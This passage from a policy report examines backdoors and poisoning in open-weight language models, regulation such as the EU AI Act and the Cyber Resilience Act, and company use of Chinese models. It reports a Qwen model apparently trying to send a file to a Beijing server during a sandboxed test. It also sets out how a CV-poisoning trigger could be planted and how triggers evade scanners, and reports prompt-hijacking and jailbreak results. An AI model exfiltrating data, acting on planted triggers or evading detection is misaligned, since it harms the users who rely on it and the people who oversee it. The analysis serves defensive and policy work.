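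The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, written while the Act was still a proposal, stresses that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. Protections outside the model, such as limits on what it can read or do, should therefore count towards compliance.

Providers that breach their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Article 99*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the penalty rules. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

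### A later deadline and an unfinished standard

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

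The European Commission proposed that the AI Act's requirements start only once standards and guidance were available, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Firms could therefore have a duty to deal with poisoning in December 2027 before there is a finished standard for how to do it.

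Systems already in use before the deadline are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption could discourage firms from replacing a model they suspect of containing a backdoor, because the replacement might count as a significant design change and bring the system under those duties.

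Providers are waiting for *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that covers the cybersecurity part of Article 15. If the EU accepts the final version as a harmonised standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it has met the requirements it covers. The draft has separate clauses on detecting model poisoning, "poisoning resistance testing" and acceptance criteria for tests, so some kind of test for poisoning may become normal.

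That test could involve monitoring a live system and looking for departures from its expected behaviour, rather than a weight-level scan, because the draft defines detection broadly. The draft also lets a provider use other measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. A provider could easily justify not running a weight-level scan while Microsoft's 2026 scanner remains unreleased.

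The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and its catalogue entry, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), lists it as not harmonised. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took public comments until 15 July, and the text may still change.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers many more firms, because it applies to manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU whether or not the product contains AI. They must assess security risks, take due care over third-party components, produce a software bill of materials, test their products regularly and fix vulnerabilities. The maximum fine for breaching the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

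The main requirements do not mention poisoning or backdoors, and the testing duty concerns the product's general security. A manufacturer that builds a downloaded model into its software would have to choose the model with due care, but could probably meet that duty by checking the model's source and known vulnerabilities.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most other duties from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and must give a first warning within 24 hours of learning of them. An exploited backdoor would presumably qualify, but the 24 hours start only when the manufacturer learns of it.

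Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the specified conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act is also deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. According to the preamble, this applies only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. A general software-security assessment may therefore not be enough to address model poisoning.

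### Voluntary standards and defence contracts

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, then developed it into a European standard, EN 304 223. The code treats anyone who creates or adapts a model as a developer, so it covers firms that only fine-tune models. Under the code, developers should test a model's security before releasing it, publish hashes so that others can check its files, and record where public training data came from. The code recommends this record because people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

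EN 304 223 does not give a provider the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. It calls for security testing but does not prescribe a weight-level scan. Its main value is that a customer can cite it by number in a contract, which is more precise than asking for "secure AI".

NIST's guide to adversarial machine learning, from March 2025, covers backdoors in more detail than any of the laws. It explains how attackers plant them and describes defences such as trigger reconstruction and model inspection, but it sets no requirements for firms. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is also voluntary. It adapts the agency's widely used cybersecurity framework to AI and sets priorities for protecting AI systems.

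US defence suppliers face more pressure. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Defense Department 180 days to adopt a security policy for its AI, covering threats such as model tampering and supply-chain attacks. The act also requires the department to write a security framework for AI suppliers, covering risks including data poisoning, and to put it into contracts. Congress left the choice of tests to the department, so the effect on scanning depends on the contract terms. A supplier that ignored those terms could lose business, which may matter more to it than a fine.

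| Instrument | Whom it binds | Names poisoning or backdoors | Test required | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Data and model poisoning | None specified; measures "where appropriate" | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software | Not in its main requirements | Regular security tests, none specific to models | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 for most duties |
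| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract cites them | Data poisoning | Security testing before release | None | Available now |
| US defence act, fiscal 2026 | The Defense Department, and suppliers through contracts | Poisoning and tampering | Left to the department | Loss of contract and other contract remedies | Department policy due June 2026 |
| NIST guide to adversarial machine learning | Nobody | Both | None | None | March 2025 |
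| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Nobody | Data poisoning | None | None | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |

The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois put little direct pressure on firms that download models. They require the companies that train the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A firm that fine-tunes a small open-weight model has neither duty. It might learn something useful from a developer's published safety framework, but not whether the copy it downloaded contains a backdoor.

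### A firm that screens job applicants

Suppose a Dutch haulage company with 200 staff and a turnover of €40 million receives more job applications than it can read. It downloads a compressed copy of a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 20,000 past applications and its recruiters' ratings of them. From January 2028 it uses the model to rank new applicants.

The system is almost certainly high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example, and the Commission's *Employment* lists automated tools for matching and ranking candidates. The system may be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool can still be high-risk if it heavily influences who advances.

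The company developed the system and uses it under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer. It would also have had the provider's duties if it had adapted a ready-made chatbot, because the European Commission's *Article 25* gives those duties to anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk.

Fine-tuning does not also make the company the provider of a new general-purpose model, which would bring separate duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. Suppose the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the company trains three times on applications containing 20 million tokens. For a model of the same size, computation is roughly proportional to tokens processed, so the company uses about 1/250,000 of the original amount.

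The company and its model's supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus made it possible to fine breaches of this duty.

People who download a model from a hub normally accept a standard licence and never speak to the developer. A licence that only sets terms of use would hardly satisfy this duty, and it may be even harder to get an agreement from the stranger who compressed the model. The company would be safer getting the model from a developer or cloud platform willing to sign an agreement. It could then also ask the supplier about poisoning, though the supplier might not know the answer.

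The company then has to show that it took appropriate measures under Article 15. No authority has yet judged such a case, but the following evidence would probably be enough:

| What the measure must do | Evidence the company could keep |
|---|---|
| Prevent model poisoning | The model's source, its hash, any signature, and the reason for choosing this copy |
| Prevent data poisoning | A record of where the applications came from and who could change the ratings |
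| Detect an attack | Results of tests with altered CVs, and regular checks for strange rankings |
| Respond and resolve | A plan to withdraw the model, restore an earlier one and rank the affected applicants again |
| Limit the damage | Proof that the model can't reach other files or reject anyone without a recruiter |

The company doesn't need outside approval of this evidence before the system goes live. Under the rule in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, providers of hiring systems assess themselves. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* requires the provider to check its quality-management system, examine its technical documentation against the requirements, and verify its design and development process. Because of its size, the company may use a simplified form for the documentation. A national authority could ask for the documentation later,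 and would have to decide whether the measures were appropriate.

So the company does not need a weight-level scan to comply. It may not gain much from one either, because the available scanners are poorly suited to its model. Microsoft's test for fixed outputs looks for a trigger that makes a model's answers much more alike. A model trained to answer everything with a score may already give similar answers, so a trigger could raise every score without changing the similarity enough for the test to detect it. The company could scan the original model before fine-tuning it, but that would miss anything hidden in the applications.

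Those applications are a weakness because strangers wrote them. An attacker could send ten excellent CVs under different names, each containing the same odd phrase. If recruiters rated them highly, the model might learn to favour the phrase, and the attacker could use it in a poor CV. Ten poisoned examples were enough in Katie Paxton-Fear's experiment, though a ranking model trained on 20,000 applications might be harder to influence.

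The company has the data, so it can search for unusual phrases that appear in several highly rated applications. It can also insert those phrases into ordinary CVs and see whether the ranking changes. Both checks need few resources and would be good evidence of detection, but they would not find a trigger that was already in the downloaded model.

If the company started using the system in November 2027 instead, the high-risk duties would not apply until it made a significant change to the design. Replacing the model would probably count as such a change. The rules on modification still need explaining, and CERRE reports that the EU's AI Office was drafting guidelines on them in June 2026.

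The possible fine gives a firm good reason to keep careful records but almost no reason to buy a scanner. For this company the maximum is €1.2 million, 3% of its turnover. The invented firm in the cost calculation lost $34,000 a year by scanning. If that firm faced a fine of $1.2 million, scanning would break even only if skipping it raised the yearly chance of the full fine by about 2.8 percentage points. That is implausible while the law allows other measures.

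### Whether rules change security practice

Nobody can yet measure the effect of Article 15, but older security rules offer some evidence. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, studied US state laws that make organisations tell people when their data has leaked. States passed these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states with a law and states still without one. In reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

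An effect of 6.1% is modest but worthwhile for a rule that only requires disclosure. It doesn't show how much firms improved their security, because people who received a notice could also protect themselves by watching their accounts or replacing their cards. Reports to the commission are also an imperfect measure of identity theft, since many victims never file one and a notice may prompt some to file.

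The result also applies poorly to backdoors. A firm often learns of a data breach because somebody else finds the stolen data, but a backdoor may never be noticed. A duty to disclose known backdoors would therefore produce few disclosures and might discourage firms from looking for them.

Rules that push firms towards a particular control have a less encouraging record. Many US breach laws don't require organisations to notify people if the lost data was encrypted, which gives them a reason to encrypt. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Miller and Tucker found no fall in publicised data losses among US hospitals that used encryption. Losses from insider fraud and missing computers rose. Encryption does not stop an employee who has legitimate access, and staff may become careless with a laptop they believe is safe. The hospitals that adopted encryption may also have differed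 from the others in ways that are hard to measure.

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared investments that healthcare organisations made before a security failure with those made after one. Investing beforehand was associated with fewer later failures, but the benefit was smaller when an outside requirement had prompted the investment. Organisations acting under pressure may choose whatever satisfies the rule instead of the measures that suit them. But organisations that invest voluntarily may also be better run, so the study can't prove that compulsion itself made the spending less effective.

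These studies suggest that legal pressure changes firms' behaviour, but firms respond to what the rule measures. The US attestation rules for software suppliers fit this pattern, since they mostly produced paperwork.

### Requiring a scan before scanners are ready

There is still a reasonable case for requiring backdoor scans soon. Few firms would buy a scanner unless they had to, so vendors won't spend much on improving them. About half of the AI-security providers in the UK survey said legislation would encourage them to expand. A rule could also teach the people who build models about backdoors, because the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed learned about the threats their compliance training covered. And if the law defined an adequate scan, buyers could tell a properly tested model from one whose seller only promised it was clean.

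A law can require scans before researchers have made them reliable. Suppose 1 model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and the law certifies any model that passes a scanner with a 1% false positive rate, regardless of how many backdoors the scanner detects. If the scanner detects 88% of backdoors, the chance that a certified model has one is about 1 in 82,000. If it detects only 20%, the chance is about 1 in 12,400, only slightly lower than without a scan.

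A firm that trusted the weaker certificate could end up worse off than before, because it might give the model access to files it would otherwise have kept separate, or stop checking the model's work. Attackers could also adjust their backdoors until the approved scanner no longer detected them.

The risk of false assurance is the stronger argument in 2026, because Microsoft tested its scanner on so few kinds of backdoor. A legal duty to use such a tool would create demand, but mostly for the cheapest product that satisfied the law. The flexible wording of Article 15 is therefore better than a compulsory scan for now, even though it lets many providers do very little.

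Governments could require suppliers to publish a model's hash and state whether they scanned it, with which tool and for what kinds of backdoor. This would cost little and help buyers, although a clean scan doesn't prove that a model is safe. Governments could also pay for a large, hidden and regularly changed set of test models, as IARPA did for TrojAI, but with realistic language models and many more clean models. Article 15 already requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, and a benchmark for backdoor scanners would be a natural addition.

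A defence ministry or another large government buyer would be the best place to try a compulsory scan first. It has more to lose from a backdoor than most firms, it has the resources to investigate false alarms, and it can change a contract much faster than a legislature can change a law. If a scanner performed well on hidden tests and in those purchases, regulators would have a sound basis for requiring it elsewhere.

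## Company decisions about Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned companies against building products on Chinese AI models. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026) followed a seven-month investigation. Its examples were Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three had adopted Chinese open-weight models. The companies' replies to the committees show in unusual detail how firms choose when a cheap, capable product carries a security warning.

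### What the companies use, and why

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the replies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day and a model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a model from Beijing-based Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run.

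Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer, so they had no contract through which to demand assurances about the weights.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' finding that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had given a similar reason a year earlier, calling Qwen "fast and cheap" (The Wire China, 2025). A firm that wants to fine-tune its own copy also has few American alternatives of similar quality. In the latest ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

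Chinese open-weight models are often, but not always, cheaper than comparable American ones. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model on price and performance (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

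The chairmen want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for waivers. They also propose a provenance standard and a bill of materials for AI. These are only recommendations, but if adopted, they could force a company that sells to the government to give up either its Chinese model or the contract.

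The chairmen's main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap telecoms equipment Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's reply weakens this comparison, because the company said it could switch models almost immediately for most uses, although replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. The chairmen are more convincing when they say that people can adapt a model, rename it and put it in another product without disclosing its origin, as happened with Composer 2.

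### What tests of the models found

In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safety training, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

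These weaknesses are serious, but they are not backdoors, because anyone who can get text in front of the model can exploit them without the weights having been tampered with. They also vary between Chinese developers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 public hijacking attacks, which used emails, calendar events and documents, succeeded against this newer Chinese model. It resisted attacks tailored to it better than the other open-weight models did, but not as well as the closed American ones.

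CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes behaviour that looks more like a backdoor. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, such as that it was a financial institution based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, or 30,250 prompts in total. A second language model judged how secure the code was. A person checked 85 of its judgements and found that it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

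R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when prompts had no added details. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, or about eight percentage points, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%.

The Tibet figure is also weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests. Each combination produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 responses, compared with about 48 if the baseline was the same size. If the responses were independent, chance alone would produce a rise this large in about two of 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike also found significant effects for mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, and this pattern across related subjects is more convincing than the highest single figure.

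R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights, so this behaviour did not come from a filter in DeepSeek's app.

In May 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026). In one test, the models had to write the same administrative tool for a generic user and for a US government agency. Qwen3-Coder's government version had about 130% more vulnerabilities than its generic version. Two other Chinese models showed smaller increases, while Claude's code became more secure. But the fourth Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models.

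The Israeli company Hirundo found a smaller gap in Qwen3-Coder, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). Vulnerabilities appeared in 70% of applications written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese customer. The gap disappeared after Hirundo modified the model. Hirundo is promoting its model-editing technique, so it has an interest in reporting both the gap and its removal.

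In October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian company that competes with Qwen, reported that it had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads and that the model had instead tried to send a test file to an Alibaba server in Beijing, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. Such attempts occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but Cohere pointed out that a service handling 10 million actions a week could see as many as 100 a week.

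### Planted backdoors and side effects

A backdoor has a trigger that an attacker chose. None of these tests showed that anyone had chosen one, and the testers were mostly careful to say so. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line also taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected its code. Booz Allen said its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion.

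Cohere could not tell whether Qwen's behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers favoured the training explanation. Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if these routinely saved files to Alibaba's servers, the model could have learned to do the same. Critics also objected that Cohere had investigated the cause by giving the model the start of a network command and letting it fill in the address. Cohere replied that the first attempt had happened without such a prompt, and it published its logs. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that one sceptic who read the logs found no confirmation of a backdoor. By November, follow-up research also suggested that the behaviour was accidental, according to Colville's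 *Closing in on Mythos 5*.

Politicians have made stronger claims than the researchers. When the House investigation opened in April, John Moolenaar, one of the committee chairmen, told Jones (2026) that these models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). His claim is defensible if he meant flaws that ordinary tests miss, but not if he meant sabotage.

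R1's results look more like a side effect than sabotage. The subjects that made its code worse are ones Chinese law gives developers a reason to treat as sensitive, and the flaws varied widely, from passwords written into the code to missing login checks. A saboteur would more likely want one particular flaw they knew how to exploit. However, a patient developer could plant a weak effect so that it would pass for an accident, and none of these tests could rule that out.

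A vulnerability is equally dangerous to a company shipping the code whatever its cause. The cause matters more when the company decides whether to keep the supplier. It might reasonably keep one whose model has an accidental bias and check the model's output more carefully, but it should drop one that has sabotaged a model.

A weight-level scan might not detect this behaviour. The details about Tibet multiplied R1's share of insecure answers by 1.4, which is below the doubling that Microsoft's 2026 scanner checks for, so R1 would have passed even if the scanner had tested those exact words.

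### Bans, self-hosting and testing

Governments have mostly responded with bans. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order, which became public in October, also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The Commerce Department, the Navy and several states had already imposed their own restrictions.

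Most of DHS's reasons concerned DeepSeek's online service and app, including data storage in China and security holes in the iPhone app. Only one concerned the model itself, which DHS said "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Outlook India's *US Orders Removal Of DeepSeek From Federal Agency Systems* notes that this describes a risk and is not a finding that DeepSeek embedded malware. The order does not bind private companies.

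Airbnb, by contrast, kept the Chinese model but ran it on a US-based provider's infrastructure. This is close to self-hosting, in which a firm runs a downloaded model on computers it controls. Self-hosting keeps customers' messages away from the developer's servers and stops the developer from changing the model or switching it off. These are substantial benefits for a support assistant that reads customers' complaints.

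Self-hosting a model does not remove problems in its weights. CrowdStrike and CAISI both found problems in copies they ran themselves, and a backdoor would also survive the download. If a self-hosted model can use tools and reach the internet, it can also send data out, as Qwen tried to do in Cohere's test. Cutting off its internet access blocks that route. But a coding model can still cause harm, because the firm's programmers take the insecure code it writes out of the isolated environment and install it.

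Self-hosting also gives the firm more work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing among the tasks that become the user's responsibility.

The companies also did some testing. They gave the House committees internal evaluation records, and DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers before the company authorised the ones it used. CrowdStrike recommends testing a model in the setting where it will be used, because general benchmarks are not enough. A test like CrowdStrike's can expose political bias if the testers think to include sensitive subjects.

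| Problem | Ban by origin | Self-hosting | Self-hosting without internet access | Testing before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts go to the developer's servers | Prevents it for banned models | Prevents it in normal use | Prevents it | No effect |
| Backdoor planted by a Chinese developer | Avoids it if the user knows the model's ancestry | No effect | Limits what the model can send out | Finds it only if a test contains the trigger |
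| Backdoor added to a model from elsewhere | No effect | No effect | Limits what the model can send out | Finds it only if a test contains the trigger |
| Less secure code on sensitive subjects | Avoids it in banned models | No effect | No effect | Can find it |

Some firms presumably take no special measures, but few would announce it. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. That doesn't describe Airbnb, whose choice of hosting dealt with the best-known risk. It may better describe firms that unknowingly use a Chinese model inside another company's product.

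There is no public sign that Airbnb, Anysphere or DoorDash ran a weight-level scan, or that any agency did so before banning DeepSeek. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, but its published list of tests does not include a search for backdoors. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly assessed the hacking ability and safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3, but not hidden behaviour. Organisations that wanted to scan a model would have had few suitable tools. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Microsoft tested its scanner on no model larger than 14 billion.

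### Whether origin is a sensible proxy

If nobody can inspect a model properly, companies can reasonably ask who made it and what pressures its maker faces. DHS points out that Chinese law gives the government extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold details of their safety tests. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities found by one of its models, then removed the list and said that future findings would go through state databases.

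Considering a model's origin is most useful against a developer that plants a backdoor in its own model, because neither a valid signature nor self-hosting helps in that case.

Banning Chinese models does not protect a company against backdoors planted by anyone else. Microsoft's researchers put the same backdoor into models from Meta, Google and Microsoft, and a criminal could upload a tampered copy of any of them. Poisoned web text could also reach developers in every country. Researchers writing in *Nature* found that Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state media between 3% and nearly 10% of the time, Fortune (2026) reports. Further training on 6,400 state-scripted news examples made Meta's Llama 2 more favourable to Beijing. These findings concern propaganda rather than backdoors, but they show that an American developer's training data can carry Chinese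 influence.

A model's origin can also be hard to define. CrowdStrike tested a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its own R1 model, and it often showed even stronger biases than R1. The biases came from China, although the original weights were American. A company that checked only the origin of the base model would therefore allow it. Checking for every Chinese contribution would require records that most models lack.

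A blanket ban also excludes models that do well in security tests. Kimi K2.5 wrote the most secure code in Booz Allen's trials, and GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack. Neither result proves that the weights are free of backdoors, but no American model has been proven free of them either. Under a ban, a Chinese developer would gain nothing by making its model safe, because no test result could get it accepted.

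Whether to avoid Chinese open-weight models depends heavily on the cost of the alternative. If an American model cost one cent more per interaction, switching an assistant that handles 80,000 interactions a day would cost $292,000 a year. If a backdoor would cause a $5 million loss, the switch would pay for itself only if it reduced the yearly chance of that loss by about 6 percentage points, and a reduction that large is hard to believe on present evidence. If the loss would be $500 million, a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points would be enough.

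The one-cent difference is invented, but the calculation helps explain why companies and governments chose differently. A company sees the saving on every bill, while the possible loss is uncertain and may fall partly on its customers. A defence agency has far more to lose, and a foreign state is more likely to target it. A ban is therefore reasonable for sensitive government systems, at least until scanners improve. For a customer-support assistant, limiting what the model can access and testing its output make more sense than rejecting it because it is Chinese.

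Neither banning Chinese models nor self-hosting them creates much demand for scanners. An agency that can't use a Chinese model has no reason to scan it, and a company that hosts the model itself may feel it has already dealt with the risk. Requiring agencies to submit a scan with each waiver request could increase demand. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), an agency seeking an exception to the DeepSeek order must already explain how it would reduce the risk, but a weight-level scan is not among the listed requirements.
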